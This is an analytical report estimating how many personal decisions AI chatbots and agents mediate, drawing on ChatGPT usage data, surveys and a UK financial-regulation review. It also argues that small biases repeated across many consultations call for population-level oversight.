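# How many more decisions AI will mediate per person, and what that means for oversight

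## What does it mean to say that an AI mediates a decision?

An AI-mediated decision is a choice in which an AI system supplied information, a recommendation, a default or the action itself. The term covers a student asking a chatbot which of two laptops is lighter, and software moving a saver's money between accounts overnight. Getting advice used to take a fee, a favour or an afternoon of reading. AI systems now give it in seconds for almost nothing, and people have started to ask about choices they once made alone. Whether this has a large influence on how people live depends a good deal on which decisions one counts as AI-mediated.

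### From informing to acting

A 34-year-old woman who has just started a job might have to choose one of twelve funds for her workplace pension. Pensions are a realistic example. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a review of AI in consumer finance for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, reports that one in five UK adults are open to letting AI make decisions for them, and that pensions are among the areas of strongest demand.

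Suppose a worker is choosing a pension fund. At the lightest degree of mediation, the AI *informs* her. She asks how much an annual charge of 0.5% would take out of her savings by the age of 67, then chooses a fund herself. Or the AI *recommends* a fund after she describes her pay, her age and her worries about the stock market. It may instead *set a default*. An AI system uses her payroll record to pick a fund, which the pension provider's app preselects, and she gets that fund unless she changes it. Finally, the AI may *act*. She tells it once to keep charges low and risk moderate, and it enrols her in a fund, then moves her to another next spring without asking. This last degree is delegation, which means letting an AI system choose and act within limits the person has set.

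The degrees differ in how much the person must do to get a different outcome. She can ignore information, and a recommendation has no effect unless she follows it. A default takes effect if she does nothing. To reverse a delegated action, she must first notice that it happened.

Engineers have graded automation along similar lines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as clicking through a website. The levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Mills applies this scale to finance. At the operator level, an AI tool summarises a product's terms for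 the user; at the approver level, it prepares a transfer for the user to approve; and at the observer level, it carries out transactions and keeps a log for the user to review. The five levels describe how involved the user is in a task, whereas the four degrees above describe what the AI contributed to a choice. The main addition in the four degrees is the default, though signing off a form that an AI has filled in is close to accepting a default.

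Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that has to check with its user before every step has little autonomy. Better models will therefore not by themselves move AI from informing pension choices to acting on them, because somebody has to build the product to do that and somebody has to switch it on. Mills expects this shift to happen within a single app. A customer starts by asking for information, and over time the app compares options, recommends one and completes the steps within limits the customer has set.

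The line between informing and recommending is also less clear than it looks. Suppose the woman asks only for "some low-cost funds" and the answer names four of her twelve. She has received no recommendation, but she probably won't consider the other eight. Mills makes the same observation about whole markets: the company that owns the AI layer between customers and financial firms may influence which products customers see and in what order. So a light degree of mediation can affect a decision far more than a firm recommendation that she ignores.

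### Messages, consultations and changed decisions

People discussing AI's influence on daily life often confuse three quantities. A *message* is one thing a user types or says to an AI system. A *consultation* is one episode in which a person asks an AI system about a choice, however many messages it takes. A *changed decision* is a choice the person would have made differently without the AI.

If the woman sends fourteen messages about her pension in one evening, that counts as fourteen messages and one consultation. If she ends up in the fund she would have chosen anyway, it counts as no changed decisions. But if the conversation also leads her to raise her contribution from 5% to 8% of her pay, it has changed a decision she had not set out to make. Delegation weakens the link between messages and decisions further, since an agent set up in one evening can switch her funds for years without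 another message. Because there is no fixed ratio between messages, consultations and changed decisions, a company that reports its message count (usage figures are in the next section) tells readers little about influence.

To measure an AI's influence, we have to count the decisions it changed. These are the hardest to count because we need to know what the person would otherwise have done. Researchers ran into this problem years ago when studying recommender systems, the software that ranks or selects what a person sees. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. If we simply count clicks, we attribute the visit to the hat's page to the recommender, but someone shopping for gloves in November may well have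 wanted a hat too and would have searched for one.

To separate the two cases, they searched nine months of browsing logs from 2.1 million people for moments when visits to one product suddenly jumped while direct visits to the product recommended beside it stayed flat. Flat direct traffic suggests that nothing else had raised interest in the second product, so the extra clicks on the recommendation in that window give an estimate of what the recommender caused. They found more than 4,000 products with such jumps. About 30% of all visits to product pages came through recommendations, but at least 75% of the click-throughs they studied would probably have happened anyway.

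A quarter of 30% is 7.5%, so the naive count was too high by a factor of about four. This estimate is rough, since the two percentages cover somewhat different sets of clicks, but it is close to the result of an experiment that Sharma and colleagues describe. In 2012, a Latin American shopping site randomly switched recommendations on or off for 600,000 users, and those who had them viewed 5 to 9% more pages.

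There is no reason to expect the same factor for AI advice. People often ask for advice because they are unsure, so it has more room to change the outcome than it does with a shopper who already wants a hat. The AI's influence also depends on what the person would have done without it, so any claim about influence should include that alternative. If the woman would otherwise have left the form blank and ended up in her employer's standard fund, the AI may have changed a great deal. If she would have asked her brother, who reads the same personal finance websites that the AI learned from, perhaps it changed nothing.

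Nobody can observe the same person making the same choice both with and without the AI, so its effect has to be estimated by comparing groups. Suppose an employer gives a random half of its new staff an AI assistant. If 40% of that half choose a cheap index fund, against 25% of the rest, then the assistant changed the choice of roughly 15 people in every 100. The true number may be higher, because the assistant may have led some people away from the fund, offsetting some of those it led toward it. Even a complete transcript of one employee's conversation with the assistant would not contain this figure.

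A decision that AI changes is not necessarily worse. Mills estimates that British savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. An AI system that got some of them to move their money would change decisions on a large scale, and most of those savers would probably be glad.

### Why "decisions per day" is a poor unit

To calculate the share of a person's decisions that AI mediates, we would need the total number of decisions they make. Adults are often said to make 35,000 decisions a day, but the source of that figure is hard to find.

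Hoomans (2015), in *35,000 Decisions*, an article on leadership, credits the figure of 35,000 decisions a day to "various internet sources" and a 2013 book by Barbara Sahakian and Jamie Nicole LaBuzetta, and concedes that it may sound absurd. Fuchs (2019), in *Nudges*, a piece for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, also credits Sahakian, but adds that the true number might be 20,000, or much higher. Curb's *Decisions, Decisions* (2019) credits researchers at Cornell University and calls the decisions conscious, where Hoomans had called them "remotely conscious". The Cornell attribution may be a misreading, since Hoomans's next sentence cites a Cornell study about food. None of these writers describes a study in which anyone counted a person's daily decisions. March Ho (2016), in *Do people make 35000 decisions a day*, had asked the users of a question-and-answer site for evidence either way,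 and nobody posted an answer.

The arithmetic also casts doubt on the claim that people make 35,000 decisions a day. A blog post, *Do we really make 35,000 ‘remotely conscious’ decisions per day?* (2022), calculates that this would mean one decision every 2.5 seconds, day and night. Excluding eight hours of sleep, it would be one about every 1.6 seconds.

Surveys that ask people directly give far smaller numbers. HuffPost UK's *How to be a better decision maker* reports 27 decisions a day, averaging nine minutes each, from a poll of 2,000 Britons for a Nintendo puzzle game. Talker Research polled 2,000 adults for a herbal products brand and got about 50. In *How to make choosing easier*, the psychologist Sheena Iyengar says her survey of more than 2,000 Americans found an average of about 70. These are marketing polls and self-reports, too weak to rely on. Still, 35,000 is about 1,300 times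 27, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Hoomans also cites the HuffPost article, for the number of choices people regret, but does not mention its total.

The number of food decisions people report depends on how they are asked. Wansink and Sobal's *Mindless Eating* (2007) is the source of the claim that people make more than 200 food decisions a day without noticing most of them. In the working-paper version, 139 people first estimated how many decisions about food and drink they made in a day, and their average was 14.76. They then answered eighteen narrower questions, six each on meals, snacks and drinks, and their answers added up to an average of 219. The published figures differ slightly (154 people, 14.4 and 226.7). Wansink and Sobal took the gap of about 200 as a measure of how much eating is mindless.

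Claassen, Mata and Hertwig offer a better explanation, which is that people give higher totals when a question is split into parts. People asked how many food decisions they make each day say about fourteen. If they are instead asked separately about when, what, how much, where and with whom they eat, and the answers are multiplied by the number of meals and snacks, the total is much higher. Psychologists call this the subadditivity effect. On this account, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions*, the extra 200 decisions come from the questionnaire. Wansink later lost his academic post and had eighteen articles retracted, but this study was not among them, and the critique concerns its method and concepts, not misconduct. Wansink and Sobal had noticed part of the problem. They remark that many people would not count dithering in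 front of a vending machine as a decision unless they bought something. That is a disagreement about what "decision" means, and it tells us little about what people fail to notice.

Theory does not settle what counts as one decision. Vohs and Luce (2018), in *Judgment and Decision Making*, define a decision as taking one course of action while not taking others that were possible, and count walking past a tray of fruit as an example. By that definition, one can list any number of decisions in any moment. Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, conclude that existing theories of decision-making offer limited guidance on how to define or measure food decisions. The pension could likewise count as one decision, as three (fund, contribution and retirement age), or as twelve if turning down each of the other funds counts.

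Suppose AI mediates three of a person's choices each day. That is 11% of the total if the person makes 27 decisions a day, but less than one in ten thousand if they make 35,000. Neither figure is any use as a measure of influence. Even an accurate total would change because, as the forum post *Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?* points out, people who hand over some decisions are likely to spend more time on others.

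Measuring growth in AI consultations over time is more reliable than counting all the decisions a person makes. If someone consults an AI twice a week now and ten times a week in 2030, the growth is fivefold regardless of what else counts as a decision, provided the definition of a consultation stays fixed. AI agents will make that definition harder to keep fixed, since one instruction can set off hundreds of small steps, each of which could be called a decision. The stakes of decisions also matter more than their number. In *An investigation of big life decisions*, 658 people described their ten biggest past and future decisions, which is more informative than a count of trivial ones.

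### Bias and noise

Influence also has a direction, which matters when its effects add up. For example, one kitchen scale might always read 5 grams heavy, while another is equally likely to read 5 grams heavy or 5 grams light. For a single weighing, either scale is off by 5 grams. Over a hundred portions of flour, the first is off by 500 grams in total, while the second is typically off by about 50 because most of its errors cancel. The first scale has a *bias*, an error that points the same way each time, so averaging does not remove it. The second has *noise*, an error that varies in direction, so averaging many readings tends to reduce it.

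AI advice can be both noisy and biased. Mills notes that models may give different answers to similar questions, so two new employees in the same position could come away with different funds. If the differences go in no particular direction, they are noise and cancel out in the total, though they still matter to whoever got the worse fund. Suppose instead that the model leans slightly towards funds that charge an extra 0.1% a year. On a pot of £50,000 that costs £50 a year, which few people would notice and no reviewer would call bad advice. If a million such savers end up in the dearer funds after consulting it, they pay an extra £50 million a year between them. If three quarters of them would have picked the same funds anyway, the AI is responsible for £12.5 million. These numbers are invented, but any real estimate also has to include how many people consult the system, how many choose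 differently because of it, and which way it leans.

A single reading doesn't show which kind of scale is in the kitchen, so the cook has to weigh something of known weight several times. Much the same is true of a model, and this distinguishes two ways of checking one. A *per-interaction standard* tests whether a single answer or conversation was accurate, lawful and suited to the person who asked. *Population-level oversight* means measuring an AI system's combined effect on all its users and correcting any systematic bias. Mills wants financial supervision to move partway toward population-level oversight, arguing that an individual firm cannot see patterns that run across many firms using similar models.

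Two questions remain. How many times more decisions will AI mediate for each person by about 2030 than it does now? And is it still enough to check answers one by one when one small bias can recur across billions of consultations? The answer to the second question depends partly on the answer to the first.

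## How many decisions does AI already mediate per person?

Someone who uses ChatGPT every week probably consults it about a choice 50 to 80 times a year, counting requests for practical guidance other than tutoring. Counting every request for information or advice raises the range to about 130 to 220. These are rough figures for one company's chatbot, and they depend heavily on how many messages a person sends per consultation, for which there is little data.

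### What people ask about

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) contains monthly figures on what people asked ChatGPT from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers the ChatGPT plans that individuals usually manage for themselves. Each month's sample contains a million messages from adults. No person reads the messages. A language model gives each message one of 23 labels, and OpenAI groups the labels into seven topics.

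Practical guidance was the largest topic of ChatGPT messages in September 2026, at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Its share was already 26.1% in July 2024, so it took first place mainly because writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%. Help with programming, maths and data analysis also fell, from 13.5% to 4.6%, while requests involving images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%.

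Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the sample over the same 27 months. Some of that fall may come from people moving their work to company accounts or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because Signals excludes both.

None of OpenAI's seven topics is "decisions", so any count of decisions has to use categories that fit badly. The data dictionary published with the first version of Signals defines practical guidance as how-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, and questions about health, fitness, beauty and self-care. Tutoring should be excluded, because a child learning long division is not making a choice. But even without tutoring, the category includes things that are hardly decisions, such as brainstorming for a short story. It also misses some of the plainest decisions people bring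 to a chatbot. A question about which vacuum cleaner to buy goes under "seeking information", and a question about whether to leave a boyfriend probably goes under "self-expression". The first error makes the count too high and the second makes it too low, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

OpenAI also sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. "Doing" means having ChatGPT produce something, and "expressing" covers messages that are neither. OpenAI's examples of asking include what to look for in a health plan and who was president after Lincoln. Only the first involves a choice, so asking is too broad a measure of decisions. It also misses some decisions in "doing" messages. For example, when a manager has ChatGPT draft a project timeline, the draft also suggests which milestones matter.

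OpenAI provides a more direct measure for work by matching Americans' work messages to a US government list of job activities. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions is the most common of these activities, at 21.6% of work requests. Giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. If work makes up about the same share of messages for Americans as it does globally (32.2%), work decisions account for about 7% of all their messages. Some of those messages will also count as practical guidance, so adding the 7% to that category's share would count them twice.

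### Users and messages

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up 200 million in two months, according to Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) gives these figures in a summary of an interview in the publication Big Technology. CTV News reported that the figure was 900 million in late February.

Counts of weekly ChatGPT users can overstate the number of people, because someone who has two accounts, or who switches between devices without signing in, can be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI's own research acknowledges this. Double counting also makes use per person look too low, because the messages come from fewer people than the count suggests.

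The number of messages is harder to establish. The best total comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. In July 2025, more than 700 million weekly users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 18 billion a week, which is about 26 per user per week. No newer total seems to be public. Fry said that ChatGPT's "search-like" queries had reached about 20% of Google's volume, but that is a ratio between two companies' counts and depends on a broad definition of a search.

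Use per person may have risen since. People send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which follows a small sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. But a service that gains 200 million users in two months has many beginners, who pull the average down. It is hard to say which effect is larger. If the average is still 26 messages a week per user, users now send about 31 billion a week in total.

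The other baseline figures come from the same 2025 research. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts tutoring at roughly 10% of all messages, asking at 49% and doing at 40%. The Independent, reporting the same research, puts asking at just over half and doing at 35%. One pair of figures for asking and doing probably averages the whole period and the other describes its end, since The Independent also compares doing with the year before. The small difference in asking doesn't matter here.

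The older figures should not be combined with the new ones to show a trend, because OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million. Work use fell by 19 points within the new series, in which non-work messages made up 67.8% of the total in September 2026. Chatterji and colleagues had put non-work messages above 70% in June 2025, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that work use rose. The same problem affects information-seeking, which had reached 24% of messages by mid-2025 in the older research. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that it is now only about one in five, roughly level with writing.

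Practical guidance is steadier, at 28.3% in the 2025 research and 28.1% in September 2026. The 49% share for asking is more dated because there is no equally recent overall figure, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) confirms that asking is still the largest category outside work.

### Health

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives a figure of 230 million for January, which suggests growth of about 30% in six months. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still gave 230 million in mid-June, five weeks before the company reported 300 million. OpenAI probably hadn't updated the earlier number, in which case the two figures reveal little about the pace of growth within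 those six months.

Most of the growth also seems to come from ChatGPT having more users, since the share who ask a health question in a given week barely changed. In January, it was about 29% (230 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users OpenAI was then reporting). In July, it was about 30% (300 million of roughly a billion).

One of OpenAI's health figures does not fit with the others. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) says that healthcare makes up more than 5% of all messages, averaging "billions of messages each week". If 800 million users each sent 26 messages a week, they would send about 21 billion in total, and 5% of that is about 1 billion. To reach even 2 billion, users would need to have doubled their messages in six months, or the true share would need to be close to 10%. "More than 5%" could include 10%, but OpenAI would surely have reported a share that high, so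 about a billion a week is the safer figure.

*AI as a Healthcare Ally* also reports that more than 40 million people ask about healthcare on any given day. Spread over 800 million weekly users, that is about 18 days a year for the average user. This figure is a useful check on the estimate below because it doesn't require assuming how many messages people send. However, it counts days with a health question, and some of those questions, such as what "benign" means, involve no choice.

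OpenAI presents much of this as filling gaps in access to care, noting that seven in ten health conversations in the US happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because messages spread evenly around the clock would fall outside those hours 63% of the time, or 73% if clinics close at weekends. People sleep for some of the hours when clinics are closed, so there is probably some real evening demand, but the share would be much the same if people asked whenever they had their phone in their hand, whether or not clinics were open.

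Surveys help because they record why people use chatbots. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*), and 34% said they ever use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to diagnose symptoms. Between 20% and 25% use them to understand something a professional has already given them, such as lab results or a diagnosis.

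Two of the other reasons relate more directly to decisions. Fifteen per cent of adults use a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is a clear case of an AI-mediated decision. And 22% say they use one because it is cheap or free. Some of these people would otherwise have paid for advice and others would have gone without it, but the survey data don't separate the two groups.

Among people who use chatbots for health information, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% find it somewhat helpful. These users are likely to come back, but their ratings don't measure whether the advice was right, since someone who wrongly decided not to see a doctor may have found the conversation very helpful at the time.

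### Money

There is less evidence on money. About 200 million people ask ChatGPT about it each month. This is a much lower rate than for health, because the health figure is weekly and a monthly count includes people who ask only once a month. In a survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, AI use reached 29% among people who had recently shopped for a pension or an investment. Few respondents had done so, so the figure is rough. It also describes people making a large financial choice, so it would be far too high for a typical household in an ordinary month.

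Message counts understate the importance of financial decisions, as health insurance shows. According to *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, ChatGPT receives 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, on matters such as comparing plans, prices and claims. That is less than 0.2% of a billion health messages. But an American with insurance through an employer typically picks a plan for a whole year at a time. One conversation about that choice could matter more than fifty about sore throats and sleep, yet it would barely show up in the usage data.

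### From messages to consultations

A weekly user sends about 26 messages a week, or roughly 1,350 a year. Of these, 18% are practical guidance other than tutoring (28.1% for all practical guidance, less about 10% for tutoring), or about 240 a year. If people send three to five messages per consultation, that is roughly 50 to 80 consultations a year. Using messages classed as asking instead, which are 49% of the total, gives about 130 to 220.

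OpenAI's health figures offer a way to test the assumption of three to five messages per consultation. If people send a billion health messages a week and 40 million people ask about health each day, each person sends about 3.6 messages per day of asking (1 billion divided by 280 million). Most people probably have one health matter on their mind on a given day, so 3.6 is a fair guess at the length of a health consultation. The estimate is rough because it combines a message rate from mid-2025 with user figures from January 2026, and several of the inputs are given only as "more than" some number. If OpenAI meant billions of health messages a week rather than one billion, a consultation would take seven or more messages.

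The only direct measurement is higher. MFour, a market research company that collects ChatGPT conversations from a panel of consenting consumers, reports an average of 13.2 messages per conversation. That count may include ChatGPT's replies, in which case the user sends about 6.6.

One conversation can also contain several consultations. Many people keep one long thread for cooking or a house move and return to it for weeks, and each return with a new choice is a new consultation. A few very long threads will also raise the average. For these reasons, 13.2 is better treated as an upper limit than as a replacement for three to five. The table gives the result for each figure.

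| Messages the user sends per consultation | Consultations a year, guidance without tutoring | Consultations a year, all asking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 80 | about 220 |
| 5 | about 50 | about 130 |
| 6.6 (MFour, if replies count) | about 37 | about 100 |
| 13.2 (MFour, if replies do not count) | about 18 | about 50 |

The bottom row looks too low for guidance. The average user asks health questions on about 18 days a year, which would leave no room for advice on anything else. The top row could also be too low if people now send more messages than they did in 2025. If they send 50% more, or 39 a week, the range of 50 to 80 would rise to 75 to 120.

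A narrower definition lowers the number again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that about 6% of conversations seek personal guidance. The same share of ChatGPT conversations would be only about 20 consultations a year. The estimate therefore varies about tenfold, from 20 to 220, depending on the definition, which is more than it varies because of uncertainty about messages. The middle estimate of 50 to 80 seems the most reasonable to use in the rest of this report, because how-to and self-care questions usually do lead someone to choose one action over another.

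Each user consults ChatGPT only 50 to 80 times a year, but 1.2 billion users together make between 60 and 100 billion consultations a year, or well over a billion a week. Most of the growth since mid-2025 has come from new users. The number of users has risen by about 70%, while the share of messages that seek guidance has hardly changed.

These figures all count consultations, which may not change the decision. The averages are also likely to describe heavy users better than typical ones. If a few people ask ChatGPT about decisions throughout the day, the median person asks much less than once a week. Multiplying a weekly rate by 52 also assumes that people come back every week, and many don't.

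### What the estimate leaves out

Other chatbots are the most obvious omission. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that among American consumers who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, so at least 33% use both. Their ChatGPT messages are only part of their AI consultations, and OpenAI's data cannot show how large a part.

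The estimate also omits the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. If a man searches for "ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets" and reads the summary, AI has informed his decision, though he never opened a chatbot and may not remember that AI was involved. Recommender systems, such as those behind social media feeds, would add far more. If each ranked list that someone scrolls through counts as AI mediation, the total for many people is dozens a day, and chatbots are a small part of it. The estimate leaves feeds out because nobody consults them about a choice, but a full account of AI-mediated decisions should include them.

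Signals also excludes company accounts, under-18s, and people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data. Those who refused may well include the people with the most sensitive questions. Even within the sample, topic labels miss some decisions. When OpenAI tested a separate area of ChatGPT for health, more than 70% of the health conversations among people with access happened elsewhere in the app, often during tasks such as planning meals. A message about dinner for someone with a nut allergy gets only one topic label, which may well be recipes rather than health.

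Surveys could in principle fill these gaps, but their results differ from the usage logs and from one another. OpenAI's own survey, reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, found that three in five American adults had used AI tools for health in the previous three months. A Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 34% *ever* use chatbots for health, even though it was conducted at least five months later, when the number should have been higher. Part of the difference must be the wording, since "AI tools" can include search summaries and fitness apps, which "chatbots" excludes. Pew's number is the better one for chatbots because the survey asked about them specifically and drew on a panel recruited from random samples of home addresses. Pew also publishes its methods in detail, whereas *AI as a Healthcare Ally* gives little information about how OpenAI chose its respondents.

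Even 34% may be a little high for what it measures. Pew asked about eight reasons separately, and the food-decision research showed that people tend to report more when a question is split into parts. But the figure could also be too low, because people forget short exchanges and some would rather not tell a pollster about private health problems.

Logs avoid these problems with memory and embarrassment, but they measure something different from surveys. OpenAI's figures imply that about 30% of ChatGPT users ask about health in a given week. This is close to Pew's 34% only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is a share of active accounts worldwide over seven days, while Pew's is a share of all American adults, including those who have never used a chatbot, over any length of time.

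The per-person average depends most on the number of non-users. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and at most 1.2 billion of them use ChatGPT in a given week. Averaged over everyone, 50 to 80 consultations per user become 7 to 12 per person per year. Someone in a country with heavy use will be well above that, and a great many people are at zero.

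## How many more will it mediate as advice becomes nearly free?

A ChatGPT user's 50 to 80 consultations a year could rise a lot, because people still make most choices without any advice. Chatbots have mostly removed the fee for asking, but users still have to remember to ask and take the time to explain their situation. Companies released products in 2026 that reduce both burdens. Based on a rough model, consultations per user could grow between twofold and tenfold by 2030. AI agents that make small choices all day could push the number of AI-mediated decisions far higher, though few people use them that way yet.

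### When advice is worth asking for

A person has reason to seek advice when the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking, which include any fee, the time spent and embarrassment. The expected gain is the chance that the advice changes the choice, multiplied by how much better the new choice would be.

Suppose a man is buying a washing machine. Advice has a one in five chance of changing his choice, and switching to a better machine would be worth £40 to him, so the expected gain is £8. He would not pay an expert £100 for that. He could phone a friend who repairs appliances, but the half hour and the favour may also be worth more than £8 to him. Asking a chatbot takes two minutes, so its advice may be the only advice worth getting, even if it is slightly worse than the friend's.

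A fall in the cost of advice matters most for small choices. As a made-up example, suppose a consultation costs £100, too much for nearly every decision. If the cost falls to £10, advice becomes worthwhile on a few dozen more purchases a year, and if it falls to 20p, it becomes worthwhile on what to cook tonight. People face far more small choices than large ones, so the drop from £10 to 20p can add more consultations than the drop from £100 to £10.

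Financial advice has plenty of room to grow. Only 9% of people in the UK receive it in a given year, according to Mills. Among people with at least £10,000 they could invest, 61% keep three quarters or more of it in cash. But a lower price would not bring in all of the other 91%. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults that Yonder Consulting ran for the review, 45% saw no benefit in using AI for everyday money management, often because they were satisfied with how they already did it.

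People in the same survey still use AI less for small financial questions than for large ones. Of the people who review investments, 20% use AI to help. The share is 17% for managing debt and 16% for tax planning, but only 12% for savings and 7% for bills and subscriptions. People use AI most for tasks on which they have traditionally sought guidance. One explanation is that, without a fee, the main obstacle is time. A question about a phone bill may not be worth the ten minutes it takes to find the bill and type in the details. If that is right, people will use AI for small choices too once asking takes less time.

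Yonder did not vary the price of advice, so these figures cannot show how strongly demand responds to price. Only 11% of the AI users in its survey pay for an AI tool outside work, so most current use is free. Any further growth has to come from advice becoming quicker and easier to get, or from better advice.

### Old advice replaced and new advice added

*Substitution* happens when someone asks a chatbot for advice they would otherwise have got from a search engine, a friend or a professional. *New demand* is advice that nobody would have sought before it became nearly free. The chatbot's advice on the washing machine is new demand if the man would otherwise have picked one without advice. Both raise the number of AI-mediated decisions, but only new demand raises the total number of decisions made with advice.

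The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Retail figures are only weak evidence of new demand. Shoppers who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average, according to PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026). Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that users of Walmart's shopping assistant spend 35% more per order than its average customer. However, people planning a big shop have more reason to ask for help, so the spending may explain the AI use. The figures also measure demand for goods, which could rise without shoppers asking more questions.

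Economists use the term *rebound effect* for when a saving leads people to use more of the thing they were saving. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would find new uses. Advice could follow the same pattern. If a consultation used to take twenty minutes and now takes two, a person who asks ten times as often saves no time, and one who asks fifteen times as often spends more time getting advice than before. People may also spend some of the saved time on choices they used to ignore, such as whether to switch broadband provider every year, which would increase the number of choices as well as the share that goes to an AI.

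Substitution can also be partial, since a client may see a pension adviser and ask ChatGPT as well. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation, in which the adviser can predict what the AI will recommend but not whether a particular client has asked it. An adviser who thinks the AI is too cautious will therefore recommend more risk than he wants clients to take, to counter the AI's influence. If every client consults the AI, he can offset it exactly. He does worst when only some of them do, because he has to give both groups the same recommendation. If clients give the AI as much weight as the adviser and their own prior view combined, the paper's formula implies that he does worst when two thirds of them consult it.

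So where a professional is involved, more AI consultations may not change proportionally more decisions. I would not rely heavily on this, since the model assumes that the adviser knows exactly how often clients consult an AI and how much they trust it.

### Products that lower the remaining costs

The number of AI-mediated decisions can grow because more people use AI, because each user asks more often, or because AI systems advise and act without being asked. So far, growth has come mainly from new users. Even if everyone in the world used AI, the worldwide average per person would rise only about sevenfold, and the average per user would stay the same.

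Connected accounts could lead each user to ask more questions, because users would not have to explain their finances first. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that links ChatGPT to accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. The feature opened to US subscribers on the most expensive personal plan in May and to those on the cheaper Plus plan in June. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot move money.

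OpenAI's demonstration shows how one consultation can affect many decisions. A user asks for help saving a little more over the next few months. Without access to the user's financial accounts, ChatGPT gives generic tips, such as cutting back on takeaways. When the accounts are connected, it reviews the user's spending since February and proposes monthly limits of $450 for eating out and $300 for shopping, and a 24-hour wait before any purchase over $75. If the user follows the plan, a consultation in May will affect dozens of purchases by August, but a count of consultations would include it only once.

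In July, OpenAI began letting US users, including those on the free plan, connect their medical records and data from Apple's health app to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can then use this information in ordinary conversations, for instance by considering a dietary restriction when someone asks for a restaurant. It asks permission each time by default, but users can turn these prompts off. ChatGPT may then use their health data to answer a question about dinner even when they aren't thinking about health.

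Both features still respond only when a user asks a question. OpenAI plans to move its finance product "from answers to action". Its example is a user who gets a credit card recommendation, checks the odds of approval and submits the application, all inside ChatGPT. In November the company went further in shopping, Wahba reports, with a "Wallet" that connects to card companies and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. An agent of this sort removes the last effort required of the user, which is remembering to ask.

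### Delegation in finance and shopping

Mills expects people to begin by asking financial agents for information, and later to let them monitor their finances and carry out tasks such as switching accounts or cancelling subscriptions. A customer might begin by asking whether her home insurance costs too much, and end with an agent that moves her to a better policy at each renewal. Two US investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, already let customers connect their own agents and have them trade according to set criteria.

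Mills expects that in 2030 people will mostly choose from an agent's recommendations or approve its actions, and will only rarely just watch it act. Even this depends on firms and regulators improving reliability, access to data, identity checks and redress. Mills calls it "uncertain" whether people will regularly delegate important financial decisions.

One in five UK adults, or 11 million people, are open to letting AI make decisions for them, according to the FCA's announcement of the review. Yonder described three imaginary services and asked people whether they would use each one if it were available now, so the figure isn't a forecast. Thirty-six per cent said they definitely or probably would use an AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations. That fell to 30% for one that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% for one that acts alone within goals they have set.

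Another answer in the survey makes the 11 million look too high. Only 13% of people, which would be about 7 million adults, said they would give an AI real-time access to their financial information, and an agent that manages someone's money can hardly work without it. But 36% of people who already use AI for their finances were willing to share data. Willingness may rise with experience, or early users may have been keener from the start.

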